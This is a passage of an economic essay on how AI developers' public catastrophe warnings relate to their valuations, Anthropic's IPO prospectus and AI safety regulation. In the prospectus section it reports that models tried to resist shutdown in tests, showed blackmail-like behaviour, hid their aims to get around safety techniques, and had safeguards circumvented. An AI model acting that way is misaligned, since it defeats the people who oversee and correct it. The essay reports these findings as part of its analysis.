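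Anthropic gave its most dramatic warnings, the slowdown call and the prospectus, between May and November 2026. Over that period, its ratio of valuation to annualized revenue rose from 21 to 22. This small rise may not be real, because revenue was growing during the third quarter. A run rate for September alone would probably be above $68 billion, which would lower the later ratio.

### A sceptical developer and one without a product

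Mistral, a French developer, is a useful comparison because its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has been openly sceptical about AI catastrophe. Investors valued Mistral at about €2 billion in December 2023 and €11.7 billion in September 2025, almost six times as much. OpenAI's valuation also rose almost sixfold in nearly the same period, and Anthropic's rose tenfold. So the two developers whose chiefs signed the extinction statement did at least as well as Mistral. But Anthropic's revenue grew more than fiftyfold in that time, which is a simpler explanation for its lead. Mistral also differs from the other two in ways unrelated to warnings, such as giving away many of its models.

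Safe Superintelligence has no revenue, so its valuation doesn't reflect current sales. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company with two colleagues in June 2024. They said its first product would be a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and that it would sell nothing before then. The company raised $1 billion that September at a valuation of about $5 billion, and $2 billion more in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion.

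Investors were willing to back a company that put danger at the centre of its pitch and had nothing to sell. They may have been paying for Sutskever, though, since a well-known former OpenAI executive or researcher could apparently raise billions without warning about danger. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. She had no product at that point either, and made no comparable promise about safety.

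### Why the rounds cannot show cause

Anthropic and OpenAI warned about their products so often that nearly every funding round came after a warning. Because almost no rounds without a prior warning are available for comparison, even a much longer list of rounds would not establish how warnings affect valuations.

Technical progress also leads to both warnings and higher valuations. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and in May its valuation was 2.5 times what it had been in February. Its revenue run rate had more than tripled over the same period. Suppose a better model raises a developer's value by 50%, and the warning about that model then lowers the result by 10%. The valuation still rises by 35% (1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35), and anyone who looked only at the dates would conclude that the warning helped.

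Developers also choose when to raise money. If a warning frightened investors, a developer could wait until they calmed down, and its funding rounds would not show any temporary fall in its value.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic had less choice about what to tell the public when it listed on the stock market. Its prospectus of October 26, 2026 has 93 pages of risk factors by Ortutay's count, or 28% of the document. SpaceX, which listed in June, used 38 pages out of more than 250, or about 15%. SpaceX is a better comparison than an ordinary company because it also develops AI and its lawyers worked under the same rules in the same year. Anthropic's section contains 69,800 of the prospectus's roughly 240,000 words, according to Chakravorti (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*.

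Much of that length covers risks that have little to do with catastrophe. Anthropic warns, for example, that it may not get enough computing power, that communities may oppose data centres, and that it depends on a few large customers.

The sentence about existential risk is conditional and only reports concerns, though some come from inside the company. The passages about Anthropic's own models are more specific. Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. If Claude misbehaved in that work, the result could be flaws in future models or models "operating outside of our intended controls", according to the prospectus as quoted by Nolan. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their aims. Anthropic's ability to measure whether they behave as intended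 "may decline as a result".

The prospectus also reports that in tests, models have already tried to resist being shut down and shown "behavior resembling blackmail", according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026).

Anthropic warns that its business could suffer from a serious incident at any developer, even one that did not involve its own models, because the incident could bring a public backlash and sweeping new rules. Toy makers suffered in this way when competitors recalled toys with lead paint.

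Another risk factor is that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the damage from an AI catastrophe. The builders of the first nuclear power stations faced the same problem. As Shavell's argument implies, the victims would bear any losses the company could not pay for.

Anthropic sometimes presents using AI to build better AI as both a danger and a selling point. Mowshowitz reads this as the company's core business plan, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The safety campaigner Max Tegmark complained on the day of the listing that Anthropic's leaders warn the public about this process and then boast to investors that it is their "competitive advantage".

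Buyers also had to consider that Anthropic might act on its warnings. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its effects on others and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so if they decide to hold back a profitable model, outside shareholders can't outvote them. Mowshowitz thinks this matters less than it seems, because the prospectus commits Anthropic to letting in outside evaluators but leaves the other steps for slowing AI development to the industry as a whole.

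### Why the law produces such text

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in an offering sue if the registration statement misstated an important fact or left out one it needed to include. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has few defences, and the main one is that something else caused the loss. Directors, the officers who signed the document and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability if they investigated with reasonable care.

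Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and the price fell as low as $73.85 in the week after the listing. A buyer who sold at that low could have claimed up to $9.15 a share, because the law excludes anything paid above the offer price. If all 1.127 billion shares in the offering had lost that much, the claims would have come to about $10.3 billion.

A paragraph about extinction does a company almost no harm by comparison, especially when its chief executive has already discussed the subject in public. US courts decide whether an uncertain event was important enough to disclose by weighing how likely it was and how large its effects would be. Amodei had publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, so Anthropic could hardly have argued that the risk was too minor to mention.

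Warnings also protect a company's optimistic statements. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, courts can dismiss a suit over a forecast if the company published specific warnings alongside it. Congress passed a broader protection in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings, so Anthropic had only the courts' version for its offering. Vague warnings give little protection, which encourages lawyers to make warnings more detailed as well as longer.

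A company also can't safely describe something as a mere possibility if it has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a claim that Facebook had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it already knew they had. This legal risk probably explains Anthropic's awkward statement, quoted by ABC News, that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

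Voluntary warnings also create legal risk for a developer, and to that extent they are against its interest. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic lists its public statements about AI risk among its risk factors, because they "may be used against us in litigation". If a model does serious harm, the victims' lawyers can cite years of essays as proof that the company knew of the danger.

### What a compelled warning reveals

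The website The State of AI argued in September that Anthropic had faced unusually few consequences for discussing existential risk, and that this would change once its officers had to sign a filing about it. Signing does increase the legal exposure for a false statement, but the law also increases the exposure for leaving out the general sentence about existential risk. If a developer's leaders had talked about extinction for years while privately thinking it was nonsense, their lawyers would still tell them to print the sentence. In Spence's model, education reveals nothing about workers' ability if able and less able workers find it equally difficult to obtain. Similarly, this sentence reveals little about developers' sincerity, because sincere and insincere developers face about the same consequences for printing it.

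Statements about past events are more credible. If Anthropic had invented the resistance to shutdown to make its models seem powerful, it would have put a false statement in a document that exposes its directors to lawsuits. The same applies to its admission that its most capable models have shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people developing chemical or biological weapons. But Anthropic had published much of this before, so attentive investors may have learned little from the document.

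The law also requires a company to describe harm to its shareholders, but not harm to other people. Chakravorti compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks, compiled with the charity Oxfam from court proceedings, investigations, and news and technical reports. The register includes cases of people in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, and of a Polish doctor who relied too much on an algorithm and whose skills then declined. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and does not mention loss of skills.

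The comparison can't show that Anthropic hid anything, because Anthropic did not build those systems and the register isn't a random sample of incidents. It does suggest that how much space a prospectus gives a danger depends on what that danger might cost the company, and is a poor guide to how often it has hurt people.

### The sale

Some people had expected Anthropic to be valued at $2 trillion. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, the figure under discussion had fallen to about $1 trillion by the time the company set a price range of $70 to $78 a share on November 10. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* that the range implied a valuation of at most $1.4 trillion.

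Anthropic's extinction warning, published two weeks earlier, may have contributed to the lower figure, but so may other bad news. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell 12.25% on November 5, and an amended prospectus showed that Anthropic had gone from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Revenue had grown about 45% in three months, which was slow by Anthropic's standards. Mowshowitz estimates from prediction markets that this news lowered the company's value by about 4%.

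Demand was stronger than the range implied. On November 18 Anthropic raised the number of shares from 825 million to 980 million and the price to $83 per share, which brought in $81.3 billion. The banks also used their option to buy another 147 million shares, raising the total to $93.5 billion. Buyers who had access to the extinction warning paid more per share than Anthropic had asked eight days earlier.

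Seven companies bought a further $26.0 billion of shares at the same price in a private sale. Anthropic lists them as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC. Their purchases are weaker evidence of what the shares were worth, because these companies make chips or rent out computing power, and some of the money is likely to come back to them as orders.

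The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, fell to about $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. At the opening bell that morning, Amodei had promised to take as long as necessary to make AI systems safe. The promise probably did not cause the fall, because the shares began trading only around noon and investors had already heard it when they paid $111.50.

The 17% gain isn't evidence about the warning either. Investors had known about the warning for more than three weeks, so the offer price already reflected it. Banks usually set the offer price somewhat low, and since 1980 newly listed US shares have risen by nearly a fifth on average on their first day. SpaceX rose 19% on its first day (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

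### How many shares there are

News outlets gave very different figures for Anthropic's total value, and the share counts in the prospectus explain most of the difference. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) reports that the prospectus's November 10 version listed 13.09 billion shares outstanding, plus 2.85 billion promised to employees and others through options and similar awards. Anthropic then enlarged the sale by 155 million new shares, and the banks' option added 147 million more.

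| Shares counted | Number | Value at $97.17 |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding, before the banks' option | 13.24 billion | $1.29 trillion |
| Outstanding, with the banks' option | 13.39 billion | $1.30 trillion |
| Also counting options and similar awards | 16.24 billion | $1.58 trillion |
| Number implied by the Associated Press's value | about 18.0 billion | $1.75 trillion |

The second row matches Bhuiyan's $1.3 trillion. The first row matches Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News*, which gave a market value of $1.27 trillion at a share price of $96. The same page listed 7.58 billion shares outstanding, which is too few to give that value at that price.

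The third row is still about 1.8 billion shares short of the number implied by the $1.75 trillion valuation that the Associated Press reported. The missing shares may be ones that Anthropic has set aside for future awards or would issue if holders of its debt converted it into shares. Even if the count of 13.09 billion excludes the 313 million shares in the private sale, they would explain only a small part of the gap.

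Valuations in funding rounds usually count promised shares as well as outstanding ones, so the $965 billion valuation of May is best compared with the fully diluted value of $1.5 trillion at the offer price, a rise of about 55%. Comparing it with the value of the 13.39 billion outstanding shares alone, $1.11 trillion at $83 each, would give a rise of only 15%.

### The Nvidia scandal and other news

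Investors were already nervous about AI when Anthropic listed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, according to Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026). Investors feared closer scrutiny of chip exports, and politicians who had campaigned against data centres were about to take control of Congress. The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% on Anthropic's first day of trading, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026).

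All of this should have lowered the price investors would pay for Anthropic, regardless of its warnings. The strong demand is therefore more impressive than it would have been in a calm month, but it doesn't show that the warnings were harmless, because nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for without them.

Anthropic's reported loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 mostly reflects an accounting rule. Anthropic had issued debt that holders could exchange for shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of what it owed them, and it had to record the increase as a loss. Mowshowitz attributes the $80 billion loss in the first half to this, and notes that the company took in more cash than it spent.

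### Trading since the listing

The shares fell below the offer price within days. Huang returned to Nvidia on November 23, but Anthropic's shares still fell as low as $73.85 that week, 24% below their first close. They rose about 11% on Friday, November 27, and another 15.86% on Monday, to close at $106.45, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). Those gains imply a close of about $82.80 on the Wednesday.

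Amodei's second essay on slowing AI down came out at about the time of this rebound. A rebound would be an odd response if investors thought a slowdown would ruin the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45% on Monday. Anthropic's 15.86% gain that day was therefore an abnormal return of +14.4%, assuming a beta of 1.

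But Anthropic's share price had moved by more than 10% on two trading days in a row. If the standard deviation of its daily abnormal returns was 8%, a move would have to exceed about 16% to be statistically significant. By that standard, even Monday's gain could be chance, and a fall of $130 billion after a warning, 10% of the company's value at its first close, would not be significant.

Anthropic's shares reached a record $123.18 on December 3, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). Investors were then considering an official assessment that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. Good news about AI's abilities and reassurance about its dangers arrived together, so it is impossible to tell from that day's price which one investors were responding to.

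### What investors say they price

In September 2026, after Hubinger and Coxon spoke publicly about the danger of human extinction, reporters asked analysts and investors whether they cared about the warnings. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, answered "No" and said that whether a company might end civilisation did not usually come up in meetings. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* quotes several others who had thought about the warnings and reached different conclusions.

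Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said that investors were focused mainly on how much revenue the developers could earn. The article adds that the fear could help the developers, since companies and governments that feel threatened by AI have to buy AI to defend themselves. Singh also welcomed the attention, saying, "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow". Critics say something similar about the warnings, but Singh meant it as praise.

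The investor Paul Kedrosky reported that some investors feared the government's reaction to warnings of catastrophe more than the catastrophe itself. They believed that talk of doom could lead the White House to take a stake in the company, which would reduce existing shareholders' portion of it.

A reporter chose these few people, and what they said may differ from how they invest. But their answers fit the theory that shareholders have little reason to price in harm that exceeds the firm's value.

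Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, worried about failures too small to threaten humanity. His example was CrowdStrike, whose faulty software update crashed millions of computers in July 2024. CrowdStrike's shares lost more than a third of their value in about two weeks. The same percentage loss would have cost Anthropic's shareholders over $430 billion at the first day's closing price.

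## What the warnings did to regulation, and who gained

Critics say AI developers warn of danger to get rules that hold back their competitors. A rule that costs a firm money can still raise its profits if it costs competitors more. Whether this has happened in AI depends on which rules the developers asked for, which ones governments adopted, and who has to pay for them.

### How a rule can pay the firm it regulates

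*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes a market with one large firm and many small ones. If the large firm sells below cost to drive the others out, it loses money at once and may never win it back. If it can raise their costs instead, they produce less straight away, and the large firm can charge more or sell more even if none of them closes. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard, which may shut out small firms while costing the large one almost nothing.

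The large firm gains if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. If the large firm keeps its output the same, the model implies that

price rise = rivals' extra cost × s(1 − m) / (s(1 − m) + d)

Suppose the large firm's market share, m, is 60%, and a 1% price rise makes the small firms produce 2% more (s = 2) and customers buy 1% less (d = 1). A rule that adds $9 to the small firms' cost of making one more unit then raises the price by $4. If the rule also adds $1 a unit to the large firm's cost, the firm gains $3 on every unit it sells. If the rule adds $5 instead, the firm loses $1 a unit.

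A firm that already has nearly the whole market gains less. If its share is 90%, the price rises by only $1.50, because the small firms supply too little to affect it much.

Most AI safety rules instead impose fixed costs. A safety plan costs about as much to write whether a developer has a thousand customers or a billion. A fixed cost helps a large developer only if it drives smaller ones out or discourages new ones from starting. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that most of the theory has dealt with variable costs, which rise with each additional customer. That theory therefore applies to AI only loosely.

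Politicians rarely adopt a rule just to please one company. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 paper by the economist Bruce Yandle, explained how a firm can benefit from other people's moral arguments. Baptists supported laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because they closed legal competitors for the day. Yandle developed the idea after reviewing proposed regulations for the US government and finding that some industry representatives feared the reviewers would remove costly rules.

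In June 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's idea to AI, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and the heads of large AI companies as the bootleggers. A developer could profit from a safety rule that is worth having, just as bootleggers can profit from a ban on alcohol sales whether or not drinking is harmful. Andreessen's firm invests in startups that such rules might burden, so the opponents of regulation have commercial interests too.

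### Textile mills and cotton dust

Economists have tested the theory directly on US limits on cotton dust in textile mills, which took effect in 1980 to protect workers from a lung disease called byssinosis. Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, argued that mills with low compliance costs could gain, because prices might rise by more than those costs. *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation* (Feroz, Haag and Raab, 1995) reports that Maloney and McCormick examined 14 textile firms' monthly returns over twelve months and found positive abnormal returns.

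Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, came to the opposite conclusion. They used daily returns around 17 events in the history of the rule, from early proposals to the Supreme Court's 1981 decision to uphold it. No single event had a significant effect. Their best estimate was that cotton firms lost about 23% of their market value over all the events combined, and larger firms did no better than smaller ones. The estimate is imprecise, and they thought the true loss could be anything from an insignificant amount to the cost the government had originally predicted.

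The second study is more convincing, because many things besides a dust rule can affect textile firms in a year. If each firm's monthly abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 8%, and any two firms' returns have a correlation of 0.5, the average cumulative abnormal return of 14 firms over twelve months has a standard deviation of about 20%. That average would have to reach roughly 40% to be distinguishable from chance.

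The industry's behaviour also suggests that most firms expected to lose from the rule. The textile makers' trade association challenged it all the way to the Supreme Court, as *Supreme Court Upholds OSHA's Cotton Dust Standard, Deals Setback to Cost-Benefit Analysis* recounts. Firms expecting higher profits would have had little reason to pay for that challenge.

Some of the firms may have gained in the end. The rule led mills to replace old machinery with faster equipment, and in 1980 *The Economist* wrote that it had "unexpectedly given the U.S. industry a leg up" (quoted in Public Citizen's *Five Rules That Save Workers' Lives*). Feroz and colleagues compared firms' accounts from 1974 to 1991 and found that the survivors became more efficient after 1981, while smaller firms bore more than their share of the cost. But firms that didn't become more efficient were less likely to survive,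 so the comparison probably overstates the rule's benefits.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

The textile makers fought a rule that may have helped some of them. The chemical company DuPont first opposed regulation of its product, then supported it. DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation.

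DuPont at first resisted any limits on CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that the company promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, but argued that acting before then would endanger an industry with over 200,000 American jobs. In 1975 Johnson Wax, one of its customers, announced that it would stop using CFCs in spray cans. Other large companies followed, and the US government then banned most such uses. This left American CFC factories with spare capacity, and for more than a decade prices rose no faster than inflation.

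DuPont spent about $70 million in the late 1970s researching substitutes for CFCs, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005). It stopped the research in the early 1980s, when scientists lowered their estimates of the damage to the ozone layer. The substitutes cost more, and customers would not buy them while CFCs were legal.

British scientists reported in 1985 that they had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following June, two DuPont scientists began a review and concluded that growing CFC production would damage the ozone layer in almost every scenario they tested. In September 1986 the company announced its support for international limits. A year later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by 2000. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere,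 and within a week DuPont decided to stop making CFCs.

The company also had commercial reasons to change its mind. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs, and only a few large chemical companies had the skill to make them. Even if sales volume fell by 60%, selling at seven times the price would bring in 2.8 times the revenue (0.4 × 7). Customers could afford this because the chemical was only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, but they would pay the higher price only if governments took the cheaper product off the market.

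DuPont's managers denied that money had influenced them. One told Congress that nobody had mentioned the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. Maxwell and Briscoe consider this irrelevant because the company had already committed to substitutes in 1986.

The plan worked less well than DuPont had hoped. Electronics makers, who had bought its most profitable remaining CFC, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them. In 1990 Congress taxed the extra profits from the shrinking supply of CFCs. It also restricted HCFCs, substitutes that DuPont had hoped would meet up to 40% of the former demand for CFCs. In January 1990 DuPont was still testifying that ending CFC production by mid-1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry predictions about regulation. But in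 1991 it urged the government to move faster.

Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that DuPont benefited substantially from the treaty, but they give no figures for its profits. There is therefore better evidence that DuPont expected to profit than that it did.

DuPont's public position closely followed its commercial interest for about fifteen years, but the warning it finally endorsed was correct. DuPont had another product to sell when the law removed the first, whereas an AI developer that asks for limits on powerful models is asking for limits on its main product. The developer can still gain if the limits bind its competitors more tightly, or if they replace stricter ones. DuPont also stood to gain in the second way, since it preferred a treaty that negotiators had weakened to a US law that might have required a faster phase-out.

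### From licences to safety plans

In May 2023, two weeks before the one-sentence statement on extinction, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency license the most capable AI models and have the power to revoke those licences. He also called for safety standards and independent audits. Licensing could have kept competitors out, though Altman said the rules should not burden small companies or open-source projects.

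Congress did not create the licensing agency. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about any model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, but President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. OpenAI also changed its position. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". This suggests that OpenAI had not planned to profit from licensing, although it may have dropped the idea easily because it never expected licensing to happen.

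California's SB 1047 was the first serious attempt to turn the warnings into binding duties. It would have allowed the state to sue a developer whose carelessness led to mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to penalise a developer before any harm had occurred. After legislators adopted many of them, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who owned a competing developer, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, saying that it singled out the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

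Altman and Demis Hassabis had both signed the extinction statement, but their companies opposed the bill that would have acted on it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that developers warned in order to get strict rules. It fits the theory of cheap talk better, since the bill would have imposed costs on their companies and signing the statement did not.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report led to a milder law, SB 53, which he signed in September 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a way to regulate when legislators don't yet know which rules would work. It lets developers design their own safety practices, makes them publish the evidence, and gives the state some means of checking it. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Few people know enough to write such rules. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since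 joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models that take over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Safety plan, means of shutting a model down, yearly outside audit, no release if the risk of mass harm is unreasonable | Newsom vetoed it in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Published safety plan, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
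| New York RAISE Act | Large developers with revenue over $500 million | Published safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The details of the New York law come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the details of the Illinois audits come from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

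The threshold of 10²⁶ operations excludes nearly all startups. An Nvidia H100 chip performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second when training a model. At $2 an hour per chip, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million, not counting staff, data or failed experiments.

The revenue threshold narrows the group further. If the plans, reports and audits cost a developer $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for one that has just reached $500 million, and about 0.015% for Anthropic at its annualised revenue of $68 billion. A startup with revenue of $50 million would pay little or nothing. Developers just above the threshold therefore have the most reason to complain, but a cost of 2% of revenue is unlikely to drive them out of the market. Well-funded newcomers also escape most of the duties as long as they sell nothing, as Safe Superintelligence has chosen to do.

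These laws are a poor way to raise rivals' costs, because they spare the small firms that a large firm would, in theory, want to burden. The largest developers were also already doing most of what the laws require. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety plans by mid-2024, before any law required them to.

AI developers did not all welcome the state laws. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 shortly before it passed, while OpenAI had asked Governor Gavin Newsom to exempt companies that already followed comparable federal or European rules. In New York, the legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act with fines of $10 million for a first violation and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the fine. A political fund with money from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president,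 Greg Brockman, campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the act who was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side of the debate.

### Replacing the states' laws

Several state laws give AI developers a new reason to ask for federal regulation. A federal law can override state laws (preemption), so a developer might support a mild federal rule to get rid of stricter state ones, much as DuPont preferred the treaty.

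OpenAI published a proposal for a federal framework in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal covered preemption of state law in far more detail than how models would be measured, what thresholds would apply and which organisations would assess the models. Under such a plan, developers could benefit from preemption years before they had to meet any federal duties.

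Anthropic asked for more in its proposal, which followed eight days later with an essay by Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It wanted the government to test models much as the US aviation regulator tests aircraft, with the power to block dangerous ones. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), the compulsory tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research.

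A draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress was milder than this. After Politico published it on October 16, safety campaigners complained that it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and organisations that evaluated models would not have needed a licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

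David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, attacked the same bill as too broad. The bill classed any model above 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, or one of the most advanced. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks wrote that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, though some of the ideas could be reasonable for the true leaders.

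The campaigners objected that the bill required too little of the largest developers, while Sacks objected that it required too much of small ones. Both complaints can be true, and in Salop and Scheffman's model, a large firm should want a rule with both faults.

By the same rough calculation as before, training a model with 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, which many startups can raise. Sacks repeated the objection on November 30 and noted that the leading models now take about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times as many. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) adds that he had earlier said that small, specialised models compete with the large developers because they can be cheaper and faster. The developers of these models are the small firms in the theory, and a rule that burdened them could protect the large developers' prices.

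The number could have an innocent explanation. The European Union's AI Act has used 10²⁵ operations as a threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models, and Anthropic's lawyers may have followed it. A low threshold can also be defended on safety grounds, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a small model may soon do what only a large one can do today.

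In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Amodei replied that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to harm them, and that SB 53, which it had supported, exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. In his November 2026 essay, he added that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

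The reply is strong for SB 53 but weaker for the leaked bill, which had a lower threshold. A startup can be Anthropic's customer and also train a model that competes with Claude. One way to judge Anthropic's motives would be to see whether it agreed to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ while keeping the duties on the largest developers, including itself. If it did, the charge would be much weaker.

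### Washington's answer to the slowdown call

Trump initially rejected the September call for a slowdown, writing that only China would be happy. TheStreet Pro reported that he also blamed a "SICK conspiracy" for voters' hostility to data centres and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review of Yandle's theory, found that the kind of moral argument that wins varies greatly between administrations. Fear of catastrophe helped produce Biden's order in 2023, but fear of losing to China carried more weight in 2026.

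Sacks asked why developers needed the government at all. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) argues that a company that wants to slow down can do so without permission. According to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks also said that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" and that developers were responsible for making their own products safe.

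Critics can fairly challenge a developer that calls for restraint while releasing a new model every few weeks. But a developer that slows down alone may lose customers to competitors and leave the danger unchanged. If competitors agree to slow down together, they may break antitrust law, which restricts agreements to limit production. That is a reason to involve the government, whether the developers are sincere or want a legal cartel.

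Distrust of the developers extended beyond the right. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying AI needed no regulation, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules.

The White House later accepted part of what Amodei had asked for. His first request was that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps. The government also set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed both in November, though neither amounted to a slowdown.

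Amodei's essay of November 30 proposed legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how quickly AI may improve itself, and a slower overall pace for the most advanced models. The limits on self-improvement might require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He again rejected a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

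A waiting period would cost the leading developers more than a safety plan does. It could not hurt startups, since they have no much stronger models to hold back. But if all developers had to observe the delay, it would matter less to one that is ahead than to one that is trying to catch up. EconoTimes reported that analysts at the brokerage Wedbush did not expect the essay to change Anthropic's revenue or computing costs much in the near term. They may have thought the proposals would cost Anthropic little, or were unlikely to become law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that the proposals had received a chilly reception outside the company.

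### Government action against the developers

While the proposals stalled, governments imposed restrictions that no developer had asked for. In February 2026 Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure*.

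A federal district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. But in September a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that the prospectus warns of "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, because customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

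The Pentagon acted because Anthropic withheld something it wanted. None of the many earlier warnings had led to such a penalty. The refusal is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than its essays are, since a company that cared only about profit would probably have given way. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled between February and May, so the dispute evidently did not drive away most customers, and it may have attracted some.

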